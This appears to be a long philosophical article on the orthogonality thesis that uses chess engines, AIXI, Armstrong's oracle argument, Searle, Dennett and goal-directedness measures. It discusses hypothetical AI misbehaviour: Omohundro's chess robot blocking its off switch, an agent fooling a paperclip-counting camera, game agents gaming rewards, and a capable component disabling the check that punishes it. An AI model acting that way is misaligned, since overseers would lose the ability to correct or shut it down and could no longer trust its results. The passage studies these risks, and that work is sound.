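*Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a version of this argument using tiny titanium cubes. Someone who must sell cubes to feed a family keeps selling them after noticing that they are boring, unless another job would feed the family equally well. A mind that takes whichever action leads to the most cubes would also keep pursuing them. It might be able to calculate how boring cubes are, but the answer would not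 affect its actions.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that this mind need not be confused about morality. It could be much better than any human at judging which action is most moral, and could do brilliantly in a written ethics exam. The cube maker would have correct views about ethics and ignore them. The chess engine can't show that this is possible, because it has no views about ethics.

The last step of the argument is the most open to challenge. People who make paperclips for money also have curiosity, pride and a fear of looking foolish, and these may help make them good at it. A mind that wanted only paperclips might never bother to study magnetism. Yudkowsky replies that it would if it could see that this would lead to more paperclips, for example because electromagnets lift scrap steel. If a human critic can see that incurious agents make fewer paperclips, an agent at least as good at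 estimating how many paperclips an action will produce can see it too. This is persuasive where the benefit is foreseeable. But much useful research began with no visible use, so the agent would also have to recognise that open-ended research leads to more paperclips on average, and set aside resources for it.

A related objection is that agents that want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than agents that want them only as a means, so competition would leave only the first kind. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers this by breaking a long plan into steps. To turn distant matter into paperclips, an agent has to explore space, which requires probes, which require materials, which require rails for a cart of titanium, and so on down to pushing a lever. Each step has to avoid interfering with the others. An agent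 that wants resources for their own sake needs nearly all the same steps, and its plan differs only in what happens to the matter at the end. Both agents have to design probes and factories, which takes most of the thinking.

The same article compares this with chess. Strong engines judge every move by its effect on the result of the game, instead of running competing routines that protect the queen or control the centre regardless of the consequences. An agent that checks its subgoals against a distant final goal does something similar. Even if the checking took 5% more computing power, the agent would do better to use it than to build a helper that needs less computing power but hoards resources and never hands them over.

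A 5% handicap would matter more in a race between agents with different goals. In comments on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined two projects competing to take over the world, with productivity that varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A 5% handicap lowers a project's chance of being the more productive from 50% to about 48%. He called that loss regrettable but far from catastrophic.

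Christiano was less sure that the handicap would be so small. A large mind might need constant effort to stop its internal processes from spreading whether or not they serve its goal, and an agent with simple values might need less of that effort. He also suspected that any large system has to build something about its goal into its everyday behaviour, which would make complex goals harder to serve. For both reasons, he thought human values were more likely than paperclips to fail as a goal. If the strong form is false in this way, that is a problem for anyone trying to build a kind superintelligence.

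The payment argument makes a good case that paperclip maximisers are possible. It supports the strong form less well, because nobody knows how efficiently a very large mind can serve a goal it has no other reason to care about.

### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

Hume's other argument, which Russell illustrated with a chessboard, is that writers on morality go from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* places this remark at the end of the section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* called "Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason". The argument is about which conclusions follow from which premises, so it is separate from Hume's theory of motivation, which is about what can move an agent to act. For example, someone can work out from the fact that the sun is shining that it is warmer outdoors,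 but to conclude that they ought to go out, they need a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm.

The orthogonality thesis needs less than Hume's claim that no "ought" can be derived from facts alone. The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because it requires only that an agent can settle questions of fact without first settling what is good. How many paperclips a plan will produce is a question of fact. Two agents could be equally good at answering it, and one could use the answer to choose the plan with the most paperclips while the other chose the plan with the happiest people.

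Arbital describes the paperclip maximiser as having no standard of value at all. It works out which action leads to the most paperclips and takes it. When it dismantles a person for raw material, it is not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, because it never considers the question. Arbital offers this picture because imagining the maximiser with a rival standard of value, with "more paperclips" where people have "better", invites the question of why such an intelligent agent can't see that the human standard is more justified.

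Hume's gap does not by itself show that this agent would be good at finding facts. There are too many facts to investigate, so any agent must choose which experiments to run, and that requires ranking what is worth knowing. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and answers that the agent can rank facts by how much they help it make paperclips, since physics, engineering and psychology are useful for almost any ambitious goal. The argument from Hume therefore relies on the same claim about useful means as the reply about curiosity.

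### AIXI and other formally specified agents

Mathematicians can also try to write down an agent that accepts any goal. The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain, AIXI begins by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, including the rule by which that world hands out rewards. It gives simpler descriptions more weight, revises the weights as observations come in, and plans to get as much reward as it can. In symbols, it picks the policy π that maximises

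Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over all environments ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, and V(π, ν) is the total reward AIXI can expect from following π in ν.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about a pair of levers. In a 3-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. In a 5-bit program, the right lever gives a reward of 10 and the left gives none. For a single pull, the weighted reward is 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 for the left lever and 1/32 × 10 ≈ 0.31 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever. If it gives no reward, that refutes the 5-bit hypothesis, and AIXI pulls the left lever from then on.

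This procedure does not depend on what the reward is for. Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, so a supremely capable agent exists in theory for each such goal. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is supremely capable on average across all environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Other agents may beat it in a particular environment, but none can expect a higher average reward.

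AIXI is also incomputable, so no computer could ever run it exactly. Computable approximations exist but are still impractical. AIXI is less flexible about goals than the argument requires, because it maximises a signal. If the signal came from a camera that counts paperclips, AIXI's best plan might be to hold a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. Yudkowsky concedes that a computable version called AIXI-tl could not easily be reworked to pursue the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world.

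Wyeth and Hutter have removed part of this restriction. They replaced the reward with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of the agent's actions and observations, and proved that an optimal policy exists whenever this function is continuous. Continuity roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to the number, and this requirement excludes goals like the button. Their agent can value far more things than AIXI can, but each is still a pattern in what the agent does and observes, so a pile of paperclips that it never observes would not count.

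Armstrong tries to extend the argument from these ideal agents to real ones with a thought experiment. If something like AIXI, with its impossible resources, had to design an ordinary AI to pursue its goal in our world, it would surely produce a very good one, and the design would work whether or not the designer could exist. But Armstrong is assuming part of what he wants to show. The designer would find the best real-world agent for that goal, but a critic who thinks all such agents are mediocre would expect even the best one to be mediocre.

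Yudkowsky answers this critic by pointing to the direction of research. By early 2017, researchers had described agents that could reason about their own successors and keep their goals, but these agents needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially. Growth of that kind goes from about 4 billion steps at size 5 to about 18 billion billion at size 6. All of these designs left the choice of goal open. Someone who expects all efficient AIs to value sentient life would have to believe that researchers can make such designs practical for that goal but never for paperclips. Nobody has given a reason to expect this, though researchers have not built a practical version that pursues paperclips.

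Reinforcement learning offers a closer parallel in existing AI. A system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward that its developers define. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), observes that developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to move in endless circles because that collected more reward than playing properly. Dung leaves open whether the much wider abilities of a superintelligence could also be trained with almost any reward.

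### Armstrong's list

Armstrong also tries to make denying the thesis look expensive. Someone who denies it must think that there is some goal, G, which no efficient real-world system could have. According to Armstrong, that person must also accept all of the following:

- A being with goal G and unlimited time, resources and intelligence would fail if it tried to design an efficient system with the same goal.
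- A highly motivated human society would fail too, even with a million years to work on it.
- A rich and highly motivated society, human or alien, could not achieve G by its own efforts.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could produce an efficient system that pursues G.
- No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong says these claims all follow from the original denial and only illustrate how strong it is. He finds the one about a society's own efforts especially hard to believe, since people have organised themselves around all sorts of aims.

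That claim follows only if we accept Armstrong's loose definition of a goal, which says that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that definition, a society that makes paperclips for alien money has the goal of making paperclips. A critic can reply that the society's final goal is wealth and that it would stop making paperclips when the aliens stopped paying. The critic can then agree that people could fill the Moon with paperclips and still deny that any capable mind could want this for its own sake.

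Armstrong answers that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and the threat does not make them less intelligent. He proposes putting both roles into one program. A crude component checks progress towards G and punishes failure, while a highly capable component has the sole goal of avoiding punishment. The program as a whole then pursues G with all the skill of its capable component. This works only while the crude component stays in control, and the other component, if capable enough, might find a way to disable it.

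His argument from oracles avoids this weakness. An oracle is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to a much simpler AI with goal G, which would ask about its options and take the one that best served G. The pair would amount to a superintelligence pursuing G. To reject the thesis, a critic therefore has to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would refuse to answer for some goals. An oracle would be the general counterpart of a chess engine's search, which works with any evaluation function.

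Armstrong separates two views that critics might hold. The first, convergence, is that all superintelligences people could design would end up with one of a few goals. Against this, he repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He adds that designers who wanted some other goal would anticipate convergence and do everything they could to prevent it, so it would have to happen despite all their efforts. The second view, incompleteness, is that superintelligences could not have certain large categories of goals. Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness, and that he has not proved the thesis for machines people could build. In an earlier online draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, he said the paper would succeed if it made people argue for the view that a smart enough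 AI would find the right morality, instead of assuming it, and his list of arguments is good enough for that.

### Would the same arguments show that capable minds can believe 2 + 2 = 5?

A critic might object that these arguments prove too much. If they show that there could be a brilliant mind with any goal, perhaps they also show that there could be a brilliant mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5, which seems absurd because such a mind would get almost everything wrong. Arbital discusses this objection, and the reply depends on which argument the critic is challenging.

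The objection succeeds against the simplest argument for orthogonality, which appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that none of them has a certain property has that many chances to be wrong. The same argument applies equally to minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. At best, it shows that some possible minds have strange goals, and those minds might all be unintelligent. The objection also succeeds against the argument that every preference has a cause inside the mind, so a different cause could produce a different preference, because beliefs about arithmetic have causes too.

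Hume's gap holds up better, because an agent's preferences can change without affecting its predictions. How steel bends does not depend on whether anyone wants paperclips. But nearly every prediction involves arithmetic. A paperclip maximiser that added two spools of wire to two others and expected five would plan to use a spool that did not exist, and it would make similar mistakes when budgeting or designing bridges.

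The payment argument has no good parallel either. A large reward can get an engineer to make paperclips without making her a worse engineer. If the aliens paid her to use 2 + 2 = 5 in all her calculations, her buildings would fall down, unless she secretly worked out the right answers first.

Formal specifications of agents also treat goals differently from facts. The formulas for AIXI and its relatives let a designer insert almost any reward or utility function. Nobody has specified an otherwise effective agent whose designer can similarly choose what 2 plus 2 equals.

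The closest parallel is with goal preservation, the idea that a paperclip maximiser would refuse to change its goal because the change would mean fewer paperclips. Someone who thinks the sky is green might likewise refuse to have that belief changed to blue, because they would consider the new belief false. But anyone who wants accurate beliefs has a reason to look at the sky and change their mind, while looking at the sky gives a paperclip maximiser no reason to change its goal.

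These replies show that a basic false belief damages the pursuit of every goal, while a preference for paperclips does not obviously do so. Some preferences do cause damage. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. It can trade B for A, A for C, and C for B, ending up where it started but three cents poorer. A commenter on the Arbital article asked what else becomes impossible if high intelligence excludes circular preferences, and warned that if "any goal" means any goal a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition and gives no information about which goals those are.

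A reply under the article points out that a paperclip maximiser's preferences are not circular, so the arguments that rely on the thesis still work if circular preferences are excluded. That is a fair defence of the example, but it doesn't show how many other goals a very capable mind could not hold.

### What the thesis leaves open

Some goals can be more likely than others even if the orthogonality thesis is true. The rules of chess allow a player to have nine queens, but this hardly ever happens. Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values.

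The thesis also does not imply that morality is relative. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Orthogonality* with a dialogue between two birds. One bird says that an alien with no sense of humour would not prove that no jokes are funny. Similarly, a machine that ignores morality would not be evidence that morality is an illusion. The thesis does conflict with the view that moral truths must motivate any mind that understands them, but people can believe in moral truths without holding that view.

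The thesis also does not mean that developers can use any training method to instil any goal. Bostrom noted that even someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might not find it easy to give it a particular goal, including one that respects human beings. Critics sometimes read more into the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says it assumes an "absolute separation" of intelligence from values, and objects that what a living thing learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of every evolved mind, but it does not rule out a mind built differently. It would still matter a great deal if every practical way of building an AI tied its goals to its abilities similarly.

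In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of alignment (giving an AI the values people want it to have) as separate premises in the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He thinks it is still unclear how difficult alignment will be. If it turned out to be easy, a paperclip maximiser would be just as possible, but developers would find it easier to build something else.

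## The view that a chess program has no goals

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, but the inference from chess shows only that some criterion guides an engine's moves. If having a criterion is not enough for having a goal, an engine has no goal to be clear or confused about. People have defended versions of this view since the early days of game-playing programs, for different reasons.

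### Whose intentions?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the popular idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His evidence came from programs that played checkers (draughts). These programs scored moves by a weighted sum of features, and periodically stopped playing to calculate which weights best fitted the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener concluded that it had escaped its maker's complete control.

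Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. In the passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denies that a machine has a will. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from those by rules the programmer specified. For example, if the program raised its weight for mobility from 1 to 3, nobody would have chosen the 3, but it would follow from the record of past games and Samuel's decision that the weights should change in whatever way favoured winning. Samuel later wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

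Samuel's account fits checkers well, because the programmer wants the program to win and its criterion rewards winning. It fits another of Wiener's examples less well. Wiener expected that armies might use war games to train a machine to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for victory in the war game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Samuel could call this outcome a subsidiary intention, since it follows from rules that a programmer wrote, but it would be strange to say that people intended an outcome that would horrify them.

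*The Road to Wanting*, another page from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar point about Deep Blue. The engineers wanted to beat Kasparov, become famous and get promoted. Deep Blue, which searched the tree of chess moves for them, did not want them to become famous. The machine therefore steered towards something different from what the engineers wanted. This leaves open whether steering a chessboard amounts to having a goal.

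### Searle's Chess Room

The philosopher John Searle thought a chess program has no goals, because nothing in a chess computer means anything to the computer. He discussed Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in The New York Review of Books in 1999, while reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kasparov had been looking at a chessboard, planning, and no doubt thinking now and then about what it would mean to win or lose. Searle argued that nothing remotely like this had happened inside Deep Blue, which only shuffled symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves. The same symbols could have represented baseball plays or dance steps, with no difference to the machine.

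Searle supported this with a thought experiment, the Chess Room Argument. A man who has never learned chess sits in a locked room. He receives symbols that, unknown to him, describe a chess position. He looks them up in a rule book and hands back the symbols it prescribes. If the book is good enough, he wins games, and people outside conclude that he understands chess, although he does not. Searle concluded that if the man cannot come to understand chess by running the program, a computer cannot either.

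The argument also applies to goals. The man in the room is not trying to checkmate anyone, because he does not know that there is a game. He may only want to finish his shift. If following the rule book does not give him the goal of winning, running the same rules does not give Deep Blue that goal either.

Kurzweil complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had cited Deep Blue to compare how humans and machines play chess, not as evidence of superior intelligence. Kasparov thought no more highly of Deep Blue than Searle did. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in the same magazine, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, but added that losing to a $10 million alarm clock did not make him feel any better.

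Searle returned to the subject in his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He accepted that only behaviour matters when we want a computer to fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought the fear of a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if the malice is real, which would require consciousness. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, Hibbard (2014) replies that the danger lies in what a machine does, and that a self-driving car can be dangerous without motives. The philosopher David Chalmers had already set Searle's objection aside in a passage reproduced in Forumite's thread *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022). Chalmers argued that if we measure intelligence by behaviour alone, a machine with superintelligent behaviour would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

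Searle accepted that machines could kill people, but he denied that computers could set out to do so from their own desires. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) quotes him as finding it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. The paperclip maximiser would not need malice to kill people, however, so proving that it had none would not make anyone safer.

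The Chess Room argument rests on a distinction between facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, such as the height of a mountain, and facts that depend on people's attitudes, such as the value of a banknote. Searle put machine computation in the second group. He argued that a person who adds 2 and 2 really is calculating, while the electrical changes in a pocket calculator count as addition only because someone interprets them that way. The blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017) calls this a semantic quibble, since a machine made of such circuits might one day argue the point with us, whatever we called its workings.

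Deep Blue's symbols, interpreted as chess moves, beat the world champion. People could also interpret them as baseball plays, but a team that followed them would have no particular success. So something about the machine, and not just about its audience, makes the chess interpretation work. That is enough for the second step of the inference, though it doesn't show that the engine understands or wants anything.

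### Objectives that agree on every chess position

*Chess bots do not have goals* concedes more than Searle does. Its author agrees that, among legal chess moves, an engine optimises winning or something close to it, but objects that it does nothing to win beyond those moves. If an opponent makes an illegal move, the engine does not claim the game or cheat in return. It does not look for more games to win. If someone overturns the board or refuses to move the engine's pieces for it, the engine does not respond. The author argues that a system trying to win would do some of these things, and that a chess engine never will, however large its network or long its training, because its training doesn't reward them.

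Many objectives lead to the same moves on a chessboard but to different actions everywhere else. The following table compares three invented objectives.

| Situation | Choose the best legal move | Win this game by any means | Win as many games as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a checkmate in one move | Play it | Play it | Play it |
| The opponent reaches for the off switch | No preference | Stop the opponent | Stop the opponent |
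| The opponent resigns and leaves | No preference | No preference | Find another opponent |

Even a million recorded games might not show which of these objectives a program had. There are also far more than three possible objectives. With only ten situations away from the board and two possible responses to each, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of responses would be compatible with the same chess moves. In only one combination would the program favour winning in every situation.

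Counting possibilities does not show which one training will produce. The author therefore gives a reason to expect the narrow kind, which is that any capacity a network uses to model the outside world is wasted because it isn't used to evaluate chess moves. This is convincing for AlphaZero, which receives only chess positions, but less convincing for a system that already has a detailed model of the world before it is trained to play chess. The author thinks that a language model trained this way would become good at chess without acquiring any desire to win, again because the training would not reward one.

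A member of MIRI's staff who had worked on *The Problem* replied that the author was reading too much into the essay's chess example. The example was meant to answer two common objections, that AI will never beat humans at cognitive tasks and that AI will never pursue a goal robustly over a long period. The staff member called chess engines "existence proofs" against both. If a machine can be superhuman at a game with a certain number of variables, it is plausible that a machine could eventually be superhuman at one with a hundred times as many. The author answered that nobody reasonable says "never", but the staff member said people raise exactly these objections very often.

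An existence proof of this kind shows only that machines can do something in one domain, not how hard it would be in others. It answers the second objection only if an engine's steady play counts as pursuing a goal, which the author disputes.

The two agreed that chess engines are harmless but disagreed about why. The author's explanation is that engines have no goals in the real world. The staff member thought that engines do pursue goals but are safe because they are narrow, with so few possible outputs that someone could check them all in advance. A chess move takes a piece from one of 64 squares to another, which allows at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 combinations, apart from the choice of piece when a pawn promotes. By comparison, a 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for anyone to check.

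The author replied that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. Stockfish alone can't show which matters more, because it has both few outputs and no objective beyond the board. Connecting it to a robot arm with thousands of possible movements would help a little to separate the two explanations, because Stockfish would still search only chess positions and leave the extra movements unused. That supports the author's explanation for this engine, but it is weak evidence about a program whose search covers the room as well as the board.

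### Predicting a machine from its goal

Another way to defend talk of goals is to show that it is useful. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers how an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. The physical stance uses the laws of nature to trace the electrical currents through the machine. This would work in principle but take far too long. The design stance follows the program's instructions, assuming it works as designed. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for that, even for their designers.

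The remaining method is the intentional stance. The opponent assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, and works out the most reasonable move given those. If the computer can safely capture an undefended queen, the opponent should expect it to do so. The opponent can make this prediction without knowing anything about the program or the circuits.

Dennett claimed only that people can predict the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he thought it a mistake to go on asking whether it really has them. Someone who prefers to say "information store" and "goal specification" will make the same calculation and reach the same answer. Nobody has to adopt the intentional stance, but an opponent who refuses will have to "accept its checkmates". Dennett called the rationality of a machine that only plays chess "pinched and artificial", and he did not offer such a machine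 as a model of the human mind.

He acknowledged a practical weakness in his method. An opponent who is weaker than the computer may be unable to find its best move, and every human is now weaker than Stockfish. Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov removes this difficulty, because the prediction is about the result instead of the moves. A spectator who has a 50% chance of guessing each of a champion's moves has about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row, but can be 99% sure that the champion will beat a player rated 800 points lower.

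That prediction depends on the goal the spectator ascribes to the champion. If the spectator learned that the champion had taken a bribe to lose, they would predict the opposite result, although the champion's knowledge of chess had not changed. Similarly, someone who knows only that a program is extremely good at searching chess positions cannot predict who will win without knowing whether it is Stockfish or Worstfish, the version that plays the worst move it can find.

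The sceptic can answer that such predictions fail away from the board. For example, it would be wrong to predict that Stockfish would object if its opponent overturned the board. Dennett's account suggests the reply that Stockfish receives no information about the overturned board. When a person does something surprising, we usually suppose that they lacked some information before we decide that they are irrational. Someone playing chess by post would not react either if their opponent overturned a board in another city, and we would not conclude that they had never wanted to win.

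But if every failure to pursue a goal can be explained by missing information, attributing the goal no longer predicts anything. Someone could attribute a desire for world peace to a thermostat and say it doesn't act on the desire because it doesn't know about war. To test whether a system has a goal, an observer needs cases where the system has the relevant information and can act on it. Stockfish has no information about the room where the game takes place and cannot act in it. Its behaviour there is therefore no evidence that it secretly wants to win, and the intentional stance is justified only for its play on the board.

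### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Nate Soares, of MIRI, defines wanting by a machine's behavior, without reference to what happens inside it. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

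One of Soares's examples is a chess program that wins no matter how its opponent moves. The program reliably steers the board towards checkmate, as though it had checkmate as an internal goal. He calls this a type of want-like behaviour, but doesn't claim that it resembles human desire.

Critics reply that Soares's argument has a problem whether or not a chess engine counts as wanting to win. If it does, then wanting in this sense can't be used to predict how a machine will behave in the real world, since the engine does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it doesn't, then machines can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything, and Soares is wrong to connect such planning with wanting.

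Soares can accept the first half of the dilemma. He treats wanting as a matter of degree, and a chess engine overcomes only one kind of obstacle, an opponent's moves, on a fully visible board with fixed rules. His argument is about long tasks in a large and surprising world, such as a novel engineering project, where a system faces many kinds of obstacles, which might include someone trying to stop it.

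*The Road to Wanting* describes the range of cases between a blender and a person. A thermostat turns on the heater when its thermometer reads below 70°F. If the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater runs indefinitely because the thermostat cannot detect the fault. An insect may do somewhat better. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that left a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. He moved the cricket a few inches away forty times, and each time she dragged it back and checked the burrow again. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions.

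A chess engine is hard to place on this scale. Unlike a thermostat, it predicts the consequences of its actions and searches for good ones, and it handles new obstacles on the board better than any wasp. But like the thermostat with the stuck thermometer, it cannot check its input against the world. If its operator enters the wrong move by mistake, it will calculate just as well as before, but from the wrong position.

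### The chess robot and the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro claimed that without careful design, even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous and would, among other things, resist being switched off. A robot that values winning has a reason to resist, because it can't win any more games once it is off.

Suppose a robot values each win equally and expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on. If someone reaches for the switch and the robot does nothing, it will win no more games. If it blocks the switch, it loses one game because of the interruption and wins the other 999. Blocking the switch is much better by the robot's objective, even if the robot has no fear of death.

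The calculation assumes that the robot can predict what the switch does, that it has some action that would stop the person, and that its objective counts wins that depend on its staying on. Stockfish meets none of these conditions. Its search contains chess positions but no switches, it can only output moves, and it scores only the position it is given.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes this objection in general terms. Programmers define the set of possibilities that an algorithm searches, and its goal has meaning only within that set. For a chess program, the set is the game of chess. The post concludes that such a program could not start pursuing victory in the outside world, no matter how much computing power it had, because its goal does not apply to strategies outside the game.

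The post agrees that an algorithm whose search included actions away from the board might find the tactics Omohundro feared. For example, a military drone that had been taught chess might kill its opponent. But the author says that bringing in such an algorithm begs the question. That objection is fair against an argument that is supposed to apply to ordinary chess programs, but it isn't very reassuring if people are building systems that can act in many settings, because the post accepts what Omohundro says about those.

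A wider search is not enough to make a system resist being switched off, because its objective also has to favour staying on. A system that could act anywhere and was trained never to lose at chess might refuse every game, since that is the easiest way to avoid losing. It would also have no reason to resist being switched off, because a machine that is off cannot lose. Its search would be as wide as that of Omohundro's robot, but its objective would lead to the opposite behaviour.

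Omohundro's robot therefore shows what a chess program would need before an argument about the chessboard applied to the room around it. Making the program better at chess adds none of this. *Chess bots do not have goals* suggests that Yudkowsky and many others may expect even a chess bot to become dangerous with enough optimisation, but the MIRI staff member had never heard anyone express that belief.

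### Measuring goal-directedness

Dennett's idea can also be turned into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores how well a given goal helps to predict a system's choices. The calculation has four stages:

1. Choose a utility function for the possible outcomes.
2. Imagine a range of players with that utility function, from completely random to perfect. Each is as random as possible for how well it does.
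3. Find the imaginary player whose choices best match those of the real system.
4. Measure how much better this player predicts the system's choices than a uniform guess does.

For a single choice among n options, the score in bits is

MEG = average of log₂ q(a) + log₂ n

Here a is the option the system chooses, and q(a) is the probability that the best-matching imaginary player assigns to it. The score for a series of choices is the sum of the scores for the individual choices.

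Suppose a program has two moves, one winning and one losing. If it always plays the winning move, the best match is the perfect player, with q = 1, and the score is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. If it plays the winning move 90% of the time, the best match also plays it 90% of the time, and the score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 1 ≈ 0.53 bits. If it chooses at random, the score is 0, because the goal doesn't help predict its moves.

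A strong engine gets a high score by this measure. If it always finds the only winning move among 32 legal ones, it scores log₂ 32 = 5 bits for that move. The score is lower when several moves are equally good. If four of the 32 win, a perfect player would choose among them at random, so the engine scores log₂ 32 − log₂ 4 = 3 bits. Knowing the goal lets us predict that the engine will choose a winning move, but not which one. AlphaGo's slack moves were choices among several winning moves.

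The measure can also distinguish objectives that favor the same chess moves, provided the system faces another choice where they favor different actions. Suppose a robot chooses between a winning and a losing chess move, then either blocks an off switch or ignores it. It always plays the winning move. Two possible objectives are "choose the best legal move" and "win by any means". Suppose also that the two choices matter equally under the second objective.

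| What the robot does about the switch | Score for "choose the best legal move" | Score for "win by any means" |
|---|---|---|
| Always ignores it | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always blocks it | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The result is zero because a single imaginary player has to match both choices. A player skilled enough to find the winning move would also block the switch, so it predicts the first choice well and the second badly. Overall, no player with that objective does better than a uniform guess. The narrower objective doesn't depend on the switch, so a player with that objective can predict the chess move while doing no better or worse than a uniform guess on the other choice.

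Stockfish never faces the second choice. With only one option, n = 1 and log₂ n = 0, so the switch adds nothing to its score for either objective. Both objectives score 1 bit, so the measure does not distinguish between them. The sceptic and the MIRI staff member could agree on all of these numbers but would still disagree about whether a high score on the board is enough to call winning the engine's goal.

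MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to systems whose utility function is unknown. An observer might try many utility functions and keep the best score, but must exclude some of them, because otherwise one will always reward exactly what the system does. For example, a program that always played the first legal move in alphabetical order would get a perfect score for the goal of playing alphabetically. The list of options also matters, since the robot's score changed once the list included the switch.

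If observers choose the candidate goals and the options, their choices partly determine the answer. The title of a later paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), expresses this worry. It would not have bothered Dennett, who defined an intentional system relative to someone trying to predict it. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes a formula will show whether a machine really has goals. In 2025, Tom Everitt, one of the developers of MEG, and his colleagues went on to evaluate the goal-directedness of large language models, which face many more kinds of choice than a chess engine does.

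### What is left of the inference

If the sceptic is right that a chess engine has no goals, the first three steps of the inference still hold, because they refer only to a criterion. The engine's skill also remains a counterexample to the claim that great skill always requires an examined goal, since an engine with no goals has not examined one.

If the sceptic is right, the inference loses its example of a machine that pursues a goal no human shares. A chess engine never doubts the value of winning, but on the sceptic's view this is because it has no goal to doubt and no ability to doubt one. The engine therefore gives no evidence about what would happen if a machine could represent its own goal and consider whether to keep it. Support for that part of the case has to come from the argument from payment and the formal models of agents.

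If the sceptic is right that skill does not bring goals with it, people might build very capable tools that have no goals. *Chess bots do not have goals* suggests a theorem prover, which could help researchers work out how to align more general systems. The MIRI staff member guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are basically safe, although some ways of building one might not be.

But skill without a goal is also what Armstrong's argument from oracles requires, since people or other programs can use such a tool for their own goals. A teacher preparing a lesson and a cheat with a hidden earpiece can both use Stockfish and get equally good moves.

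## The view that a general intelligence would question its goal

A chess engine never questions whether winning is worthwhile because it has no way to do so. People can ask whether a game is worth playing, and they sometimes stop when they decide it isn't. Some philosophers conclude that the engine keeps its goal only because its intelligence is narrow, and that a machine with intelligence as broad as ours could rethink its goal.

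Two of them, Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this into an objection to the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. People may realistically build a superintelligence, and they would be unable to control it.
2. An agent with any level of intelligence can have any goal.
3. Superintelligence therefore puts humanity's survival at risk.

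Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, the machine escapes control because it thinks as we do, but far better and in virtually every field. They call this general intelligence. The second premise is true of intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense, which they call instrumental intelligence. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning between premises.

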